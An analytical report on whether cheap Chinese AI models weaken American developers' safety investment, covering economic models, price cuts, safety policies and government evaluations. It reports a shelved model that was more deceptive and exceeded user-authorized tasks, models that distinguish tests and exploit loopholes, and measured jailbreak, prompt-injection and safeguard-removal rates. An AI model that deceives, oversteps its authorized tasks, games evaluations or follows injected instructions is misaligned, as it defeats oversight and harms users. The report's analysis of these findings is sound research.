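*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explains why businesses might pay for a safer model. A provider sells access to its model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine. The agency will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the provider can earn higher fees by making its model safer, even though the accidents cost it nothing directly.

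In the model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per booking is:

c = a + b ÷ S^β

Here S is the total amount of effective safety training, measured in data, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The avoidable cost of accidents is b, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. The provider's general data helps each agency less than data about its own business would. If an agency pays λ for each unit of data, and A is the profit it gains when its unit cost falls, it keeps adding data until:

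S = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals. It counts those bookings as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when bookings move between agencies. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. But when more agencies share the same market, each has fewer bookings over which to spread the cost of safety, so each invests less.

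The next table applies the paper's formulas to a market of fixed size, with β = 1 and moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). It assumes the agencies still do some of the safety training themselves.

| Competing agencies | Safety level of each (two agencies = 100) | Compared with the level that maximizes industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15% higher |
| 4 | 87 | 41% higher |
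| 8 | 72 | 83% higher |

So competition can lower the level of safety while widening the gap between that level and the even lower one the industry would choose collectively. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that competition makes AI safer should say whether they mean the level or the gap.

The provider tends to invest too little in safety data, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. If it receives half the gain through a subscription fee, and its data loses value at a typical rate when agencies apply it to their own tasks (an exponent of 0.5), it buys only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their own training. The chatbots may be just as safe, but each agency repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

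In this model, rivalry between travel agencies, not between AI developers, encourages safety. An appendix covers the case where the agencies can use another provider or an open-weight model instead. The provider has to lower its fee, but its best level of safety investment stays the same, because an extra unit of safety data still adds as much to what each agency will pay. The model has no budget effect because a provider can finance any investment that pays for itself, as long as it stays in business. A developer that has to persuade nervous investors may not be able to finance all such investments.

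Losing customers is worse for safety than lowering fees. Under the paper's formula, with the same exponent of 0.5, a provider that lost half its agencies would cut its safety investment by about three quarters. Agencies that moved to an open-weight model would also lose the provider's extra training, have to do their own, and generally end up with less safety in total.

The quality effect is weakest where AI could do the most harm, because b includes only the agency's own costs. If an accident costs the agency $1 and outsiders $9, then with β = 1 the agency chooses about a third of the safety it would choose if it paid the full $10. If outsiders bear the whole cost, b is zero and the agency buys no protection against that kind of accident. A bank, for example, benefits when its chatbot doesn't insult customers, but not when it refuses to help a stranger design a virus. The paper leaves catastrophic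 risks out of its analysis.

Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability would not help, because the provider would pass the cost on through higher fees. Liability for harm that nobody pays for now would encourage safety if training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the new costs would mainly shrink the market, leaving less money for safety. Taking harm to consumers into account can even lower the best level of safety investment, because a safer model attracts more use and training cannot prevent every accident.

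### What cheap imports did to research

Nobody has measured these effects for AI as carefully as economists have measured the effects of Chinese imports on manufacturers. The closest evidence on budgets is about research spending.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, studied companies listed on North American stock exchanges between 1991 and 2007. Because American industries that were already declining might both import more and invent less, the researchers used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase in American imports that came from China's own progress. For each percentage point of an American market that Chinese imports gained, the affected companies' worldwide sales fell by about 0.8 per cent relative to others, their research spending by about 1 per cent and their patents by 1.1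 to 1.4 per cent. These companies had not been falling behind before 1991.

Research shrank roughly as much as the companies did, as the budget effect predicts. The damage was greater at companies that were already less profitable or had less capital, where patents fell even relative to sales.

*Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) found the opposite in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of imports rose by 10 percentage points, patents at the affected firms rose by 3.2 per cent. Research spending, computer use and productivity also rose, while less advanced firms shrank or closed. A cleaner test used the end of textile quotas after China joined the WTO in 2001. The quotas had covered 77 per cent of cotton fabric products but only 2 per cent of wool ones, for reasons dating from the 1950s that probably had nothing to do with recent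 technology.

The European result for patents has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, re-examined the data and found that patents per firm fell by 94 per cent between 2000 and 2005 both in the textile industries with binding quotas and in the others, apparently because the records tapered off. Bloom and colleagues had added one to every patent count so that they could take logarithms of counts that included zeros. In the industries with binding quotas, this turned a fall from 0.72 to 0.042 patents per firm into a fall from 1.72 to 1.042, or 39 per cent. In the others, it turned a fall from 1.97 to 0.11 into a fall of 63 per cent. Firms in the industries with binding quotas therefore looked more inventive, although patents had fallen by the same proportion in both groups. Campbell and Mau also corrected coding errors in another test that should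 have avoided this problem, and the positive effect disappeared or became negative, depending on the controls.

Bloom and colleagues point out in *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021) that the criticism concerns one of their nine results. Their findings on productivity, computers and the growth of more advanced firms may well be right, but the patent finding is now poor evidence that cheap imports encourage invention.

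Autor and colleagues suggest that both results could still be true, because the effect may depend on how far apart the competitors are. Firms close together innovate to escape competition, while firms far behind give up. The leading American AI developers are close together, so they might well respond to cheap rivals with more research.

More research could make the race more dangerous, however. Patents and research budgets do not distinguish safety research from capability research, and a developer trying to escape competition has an obvious reason to favour capability. If AI developers behaved like the manufacturers Autor and colleagues studied, they would do less of both, and the race would slow down. The numbers should not be applied to AI in any case, because the manufacturers were losing sales and most could not raise billions from investors to cover a loss, whereas Anthropic's revenue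 is growing quickly.

### What cheap imports did to workplace safety

Workplace injuries are a better comparison because they measure safety directly. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) used injury records from about 172,000 American manufacturing plants between 1996 and 2007, and the same method of isolating China's own export growth. Chinese competition added an average of 0.51 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers. It added 1.02 at the smallest plants and had no clear effect at the largest. From 2001 to 2007 it caused between 62,000 and 90,000 cases a year, about 7 per cent of all cases in manufacturing.

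McManus and Schaur's explanation is that managers must choose between pushing workers to produce more and taking time to keep them safe. An accident raises insurance premiums, disrupts production and harms the company's reputation, but much of that cost comes later, and a company that has closed does not pay it. If an accident would cost a plant $1 million in later years but the plant has a 40 per cent chance of closing first, its managers have reason to treat the cost as only $600,000. They therefore accept more accidents in return for higher output, which may help the plant survive a little longer.

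In *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers*, Li and Liang (2022) studied the reverse case, plants that gained foreign customers. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate by 0.7 per cent, as one would expect if better business pays for more safety. The improvement was greater at plants that were already fairly safe.

The evidence on imports is mixed. Other economists have found that American industries facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a larger share of safe jobs. Both sets of findings could be right, because an industry's average injury rate can fall when its most dangerous jobs disappear, even if the remaining plants become less careful.

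The injury studies suggest looking first at the financially weakest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the large plants, where the effect was unclear. A small developer that may run out of money within a year has much more reason to skip a test whose benefits would come later. The comparison probably understates the danger in one way, because an injured worker costs the employer money immediately, while many victims of a misused AI model would have no connection with its developer. But it also overstates the danger, because AI developers can often raise new money where a small factory would close.

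### When there is less to lose

Banking provides a warning about the prize effect. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Every bank paid the same rate for the insurance, so a bank that took more risk kept the extra profit and left much of the possible loss to the insurer. Keeley hypothesized that banks had avoided too much risk because a bank that failed would lose its valuable licence to operate in a protected market. As competition reduced the value of that licence, banks had less to lose by failing.

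Suppose a bank's future profits are worth $100 million and it can make a bet with an even chance of winning $60 million or going bankrupt. The expected gain is $30 million and the expected loss is $50 million, so the bank declines. If competition reduces its future profits to $40 million, the expected loss is only $20 million, and the bank takes the bet.

In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986, and found that banks took more risk as the value of their future profits declined. Later tests gave mixed results.

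The profits an AI developer can earn only by being first therefore encourage it to rush, while those it would lose after a serious accident encourage it to be careful. Low prices can reduce both. In the earlier example, the expected cost of accidents stayed at $2 billion, so the developer stopped skipping tests when its lead lost value. If $1 billion of that cost was lost future business, and cheap rivals had already taken that business, the cost of skipping the tests would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would skip them again for an expected gain of $1.5 billion.

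The comparison with banks also applies to the subsidized developer. Like an insured bank and its depositors, a company and investors who expect a government rescue have less reason to worry about the cost of a serious accident. An open-ended promise of support would therefore be more dangerous than a fixed grant of the same value. However, a government can punish the managers of a company it rescues, and there is no public evidence that Beijing has promised to rescue DeepSeek or Moonshot.

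## How to check whether other developers have cut safety work

We cannot tell from theory whether cheap rivals make a developer more or less careful, so we have to look at what developers have done. There is good evidence that cheap models helped push American prices down in 2026. The evidence that developers have cut safety work is patchier, and very little of it points to Chinese competition as the cause.

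### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models on 30 July 2026, about three weeks after releasing them. On 10 August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Place in the range | Price per million output tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheapest | $6 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | $15 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strongest | unchanged | unchanged |
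| Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle | $10, due to rise to $15 | $10 |

Anthropic's decision amounted to a price cut. According to *限时打折引流，Anthropic发布变相涨价版中端模型* (吕, 2026), Sonnet 5 splits text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Text that cost $15 to generate with the predecessor therefore costs at most $13.50 at the $10 rate, but could have cost about $20 after the planned rise.

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributes its price cuts to efficiency and does not mention Chinese rivals. The only competing model it compares with Luna is Anthropic's Fable 5, which is American. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gives much the same explanation in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the models, which lowered serving costs by 20 per cent, and raised the efficiency of token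 generation by more than 15 per cent. If both gains applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost per token by about 30 per cent, which would justify a price of about $4.20. The new price is $1.20. OpenAI lists other improvements without putting numbers on them, but it probably also accepted a lower margin.

杨 links Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 5's low price permanently to customers' need for predictable costs and the company's coming share sale in *取消涨价50%计划！Anthropic永久锁定Sonnet 5低价，AI代理成本趋稳*, but quotes nothing from the company about China. Google, by contrast, said that its new Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less per task than Kimi K3 and other Chinese models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026).

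Journalists mostly saw Chinese competition as an influence on the price cuts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes American developers fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions the same pressure alongside OpenAI's "heated battle" with Anthropic. The most useful report on motive is Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026), published two weeks before the cuts. Chang wrote that OpenAI's chief executive was considering a 75 per cent cut to counter both Claude's gains and cheap Chinese models.

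The size of the price cuts fits that account. OpenAI cut prices most on its low-end models, where cheap models are good substitutes, and kept the price of its strongest model the same. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Flash came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding, at 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Anthropic. But Google and Microsoft also sell cheap models, so the pattern doesn't show whether the pressure came from Chinese or American competitors. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September. Those releases look much more like responses to each other than to DeepSeek.

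The pressure has at most slowed Anthropic's growth. According to Sacra, a data company, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third, which included the price war. Customers also tried Chinese models for reasons other than price. 吕 notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted foreign developers in June while the US government was restricting access to Fable 5.

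### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders have to rely on indirect measures to check whether a developer has cut safety work. Safety budgets are mostly secret because nobody requires developers to publish them. A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts at all, and a listed one can report research spending as a single figure. Safety work is also hard to separate from other development, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

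| Measure | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Departures, job adverts, authors of papers | Companies define safety jobs differently |
| Share of computing | Occasional pledges | Outsiders cannot check them |
| Days of testing before release | Vague statements and leaks | The starting date is unclear |
| Delayed or cancelled releases | Announcements and press reports | Delays have many causes, and skipped tests leave no trace |
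| Safety policies | The text of each version | Conduct may differ from the text |
| Independent ratings | Grades and methods | Grades partly reward disclosure |

Promises of computing power for safety work can prove little. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that much. If the report is right, OpenAI neglected safety work eight months before DeepSeek released R1, so cheap Chinese models cannot have been the cause.

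Testing time seems to have shortened, but the figures measure different things. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023, a period that included training as well as testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its newer models. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals it named were Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" on safeguards, looking for weaknesses and hardening the system against attacks. Treating these figures as one trend would be misleading. A usable measure would be the number of days between giving testers a nearly final model and releasing it to customers.

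A developer that still tests for four weeks, as it did two years ago, may now learn less from those tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because more models can distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in it. Automated tests can make the same four weeks more informative, since they fit more checks into each day.

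Spending is a poor guide when AI does some of the safety work, because cheaper models can lower the cost of that work. For example, OpenAI uses a model to review risky actions by its coding agents before they happen. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, switching this review to Luna should make it about ten times cheaper. If OpenAI then reviewed five times as many actions, it would still spend only about half as much, and someone comparing budgets could wrongly conclude that it had cut safety work.

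Safety's share of research computing is also hard to interpret. If a developer triples its research computing and lowers safety's share from 10 to 5 per cent, safety research gets 50 per cent more computing than before, but capability research gets more than three times as much. This counts as a cut if the danger grows in proportion to the developer's total research, but may not if the danger grows more slowly.

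Ratings such as the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, combine many of these measures into a grade. They are better for comparing companies in one year than for tracking one company over time, because the raters change their questions and a company can improve its grade by publishing more about the same work.

### Changes in published safety policies

Safety policies are the clearest record, because old versions stay available and an analyst can compare them line by line. These policies describe what a developer will do when its models become capable of serious harm, and most of the commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a policy in 2025.

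Anthropic has made the most important change. Its original 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, a system that in its words "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses the word "implicitly" because the policy's logic required a pause but Anthropic never promised one outright. One longtime critic says employees still understood the pause as binding, and told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast like Ulysses.

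In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which replaced the pause with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company sets and grades itself against. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that one company's pause would not make the world safer while the others raced ahead. The argument has merit, and it also suits Anthropic. In Gan's model, though, one developer's caution still provides about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

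Other policies let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival does without them.

| Policy | What a rival's conduct would allow | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Looser limits in an extreme emergency | A "rogue state", as an example |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the policy may depend on whether others adopt similar protections | None |
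| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusted requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None |

OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, had no such clause. When the company added one, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. A clause like this allows a developer to weaken its safeguards but doesn't show that it has done so. The promised announcement makes any use of the clause fairly easy to monitor.

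None of these clauses mentions price. A rival triggers OpenAI's clause by releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, whether it charges 28 cents or $50. Open weights matter more here than subsidies, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios points out that Moonshot released K3 only ten weeks later. If an open-weight model crossed one of the danger thresholds, American developers could cite these clauses to justify loosening their own rules, even if they had lost no customers.

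The dates are evidence against cheap Chinese models being the main cause so far. Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026, five months before K3 and the July price war. Kaplan named no competitor, but the companies best able to overtake Anthropic at the time were American. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1, so DeepSeek may have influenced it, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI.

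### The model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence against a general decline in safety is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of the price war. The model had been due for release in October 2026, and Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

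A company that cared only about speed would have released the model, so OpenAI's decision to hold it back deserves considerable weight. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and doing well, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the company went without a new flagship for only about a month. Businesses would also have had reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will delay a model for faults that customers would notice, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same for dangers to outsiders, such as help with biological weapons.

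Announced delays are also a biased sample, because the public hears about models that failed tests but not about tests that developers never ran. Delays also do not always reflect a company's own caution. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, about two weeks before its general release. In a statement that Willison reproduces, OpenAI said the US government had requested this limited preview. Counting those two weeks as voluntary safety investment would credit OpenAI for a political decision.

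### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is a useful check because a company that misleads investors can be sued. But it is also meant to sell shares. Lawyers also fill its risk section with everything that might go wrong, so a risk listed there may not have happened.

Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz finds that these warnings are brief and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That tone may reflect what investors want to read more than what Anthropic spends on safety.

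Anthropic seems to worry about rules as well as markets when it comes to China. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists a warning that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. This implies that a developer bound by stricter safety rules loses ground to one that is not, but it applies to a profitable Chinese rival as much as to a subsidized one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's deeper concern as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That race is about capability, and the other leading developers in it are mostly American.

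Anthropic's finances make the budget effect hard to believe in its case. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If its safety work cost $1 billion a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of its cash. But Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, six times its cash. A long price war could make those commitments hard to meet, and managers would then look for savings everywhere.

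### Other reasons to cut corners

Rivalry among American developers explains most of the evidence at least as well as Chinese competition does. It existed before R1, and it is strongest among the most advanced models, where mistakes could do the most harm. If this rivalry is the main cause, testing should shorten most for flagship models such as Sol and Fable, whereas if cheap Chinese models are the main cause, cuts to safety work should appear first in products like Luna and Terra.

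Investors could have pushed Anthropic in the same direction. 吕 attributes Sonnet 5's original pricing plan, a low launch price followed by an increase, to financial pressure before Anthropic's share sale. SAN predicts in *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* that a listing will make the company choose between shareholders and its mission. Anthropic's governance gives that mission some protection. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company remains a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and its founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. However, Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the arrangement protects safety work only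 as long as they want it to.

Faster research is a more innocent explanation for shorter testing. A developer that uses AI to produce a new model every two months instead of every six has less time to test each one, even if no rival is close. Automated tests may make up for some of the lost time. AI-assisted research also lowers serving costs, as it has at OpenAI, so prices and testing time could fall together without either causing the other.

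Government action can increase or reduce safety work. A government may demand extra testing, as with GPT-5.6, or restrict a model and so push customers toward less careful competitors. A few countries and states are also turning voluntary safety practices into law. A developer that tests more after such a law takes effect may be just as willing to cut safety work as before.

Competition has probably made developers less willing to make binding safety commitments, and it may have led them to shorten some safety tests. There is no good evidence yet that cheap Chinese models caused much of this, and the evidence that state subsidies did is even weaker.

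### A study that could isolate the effect

The most promising study would compare products that cheap models threaten with products they do not, before and after the threat suddenly grew. Economists call this method difference in differences. It would work as follows:

1. **Measure exposure.** OpenRouter, a service through which customers can reach many different models, publishes usage by task. Liu reports that eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese, but that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Spending is the better measure, because revenue is what an American developer loses. The figures should date from before the event, since customers and developers both react to it.
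2. **Choose an event.** The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the obvious candidate.
3. **Measure safety work in the same way for every product.** Possible measures are days of testing, hours of simulated attacks and the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards.
4. **Compare the changes.** Suppose testing falls from 30 to 20 days for exposed products and from 40 to 36 for the others. The estimated effect of exposure is (20 − 30) − (36 − 40) = −6 days. The study attributes the other four days to causes common to both groups, such as faster research.

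The estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how the two groups changed in the months before July. The comparison should include months before June, because OpenAI was already considering price cuts that month, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*.

Safety work shared between products is a harder problem. Luna and Sol belong to the same model family, and one team may test both. If OpenAI cut that team in response to K3, testing would fall equally for both products and the study would find no effect. Researchers would also need to compare companies and use measures specific to each product, such as how quickly OpenAI fixes reported faults in it.

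That second comparison would include very few companies. Suppose two of four developers are heavily exposed, and those two cut testing the most. There are six ways to pick two developers out of four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six. With 12 developers, six of them exposed, chance would produce the same pattern only one time in 924, so it would be strong evidence. But the additional companies would mostly be smaller ones whose models pose less danger.

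Researchers need another comparison to separate the effects of Chinese competition from those of American competition. Some customers, such as government agencies, may not be allowed to use Chinese models but can still choose between Luna and Gemini Flash. If developers cut safety work equally on products for these customers and on comparable products for everyone else, Chinese models are probably not the reason.

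B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) reports that some leading Chinese companies were raising their prices while OpenAI was cutting its own. DeepSeek more than quadrupled its output price at peak hours in August. If cheap models had led other developers to cut safety work, these price rises should lead them to restore some of it in products that compete with DeepSeek's. A recovery only in those products would be better evidence than the original decline, because it would have fewer other explanations.

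The companies hold most of the data for such a study. An auditor could collect monthly figures on testing days, safety staff and computing used for safety work from each developer under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the comparison. The auditor should also ask for the written reasons for shortening tests. A dated memo that cites DeepSeek's prices as the reason for dropping a test would be stronger evidence of cause than a year of OpenRouter figures.

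## How safe the cheap models are and what changes when users switch to them

Harmful requests succeed more often when users switch from a model with strong safeguards to a cheaper one with weak safeguards, even if no developer cuts its safety work.

Suppose a closed model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests and a cheap open-weight model with 20 per cent.

| | Closed model's share of use | Cheap model's share of use | Harmful requests that succeed |
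|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8% |
| After | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2% |

The closed developer cannot undo this by making its own model safer. Even if that model refused every harmful request it received, 8 per cent of all harmful requests would still succeed on other models.

The example assumes that users who switch send the same mix of requests as everyone else. Companies that move only their customer-service chats to the cheap model add almost nothing to the risk. But if half of the closed model's malicious users switched and hardly anyone else did, 11.9 per cent of harmful requests would succeed, though overall market shares would barely change.

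A determined attacker can try both models, so market share doesn't affect the attacker's chance of success. If the two models fail independently, that chance is 21.6 per cent. So a subsidy that only lowers the token price mainly increases careless misuse and accidents, while one that pays for a model nobody would otherwise have trained also helps determined attackers.

It is hard to tell how many users have switched. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, but some of those start-ups might otherwise have used another open model with equally weak safeguards.

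### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests separately whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it will help people who want to do harm, and whether attackers can turn it against its user.

Chinese models have been worse at building cyberattacks than the best American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

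Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also told K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so completing the attack doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

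GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026, came much closer to the frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,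 researchers say*, 2026).

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never gained full control on ExploitBench. That was a fair point about K3, but GLM-5.3's results weaken the argument.

**Resistance to misuse.** In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026, refusing most of CAISI's 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as evading cyber defences, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when testers asked it to build attacks on ExploitBench without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either, so an attacker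 may only need to leave out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

Part of this difference comes from how the developers deploy their models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards with the extra filters their developers provide. That is the right comparison for an attacker who can download GLM-5.2, but it may overstate the difference for a company that buys access from a host with its own filters.

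An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document in the hope that an AI agent will read and follow them. CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. GLM-5.2 again did better. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it resisted attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

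A model can also write insecure code. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that when the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 prompts on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the chance that R1's code contained severe flaws rose by as much as half. This matters to a company that uses the code, but it has little to do with whether R1 would help a criminal.

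### Why developers cannot enforce safeguards on published weights

A closed developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious use, ban customers and withdraw a model because customers have to go through its servers. People who download a model's weights can run it without those servers, and the developer cannot recall their copies. The main remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.

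Removing the safeguards costs much less than training a model. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee mention a few thousand dollars. Many attackers would not need to spend even that, because they could get past the safeguards without removing them. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques for doing this worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time against GLM-5.3 and never against the protected Claude models.

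Some closed models are also easy to misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs more, but the owner of an altered copy can keep using it indefinitely, whereas Google can block a jailbreak when it discovers one.

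Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who operates the server rather than who made the model, Semafor reports. This is persuasive for companies worried about sending data to China, but choosing a trusted operator offers no protection against attackers, who can run the model on their own servers.

### What a rival's safeguards are still worth

A free model with similar abilities makes a closed developer's safeguards less valuable. Suppose those safeguards would stop ten serious attacks a month if no other model could help the attackers. If a free model lets eight of those attacks go ahead anyway, the safeguards stop only two. The developer still bears the full cost of its filters and delays, so it might reasonably question whether to keep them. This is the strongest reason to expect open weights to weaken safety work at other developers, and it applies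 whether or not a state subsidized the model.

However, the free model usually arrives later. If it appears after five months, the closed developer's safeguards stop 5 × 10 + 7 × 2 = 64 attacks in the first year, more than half the original number. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it, so this figure is an upper limit on what the head start achieved.

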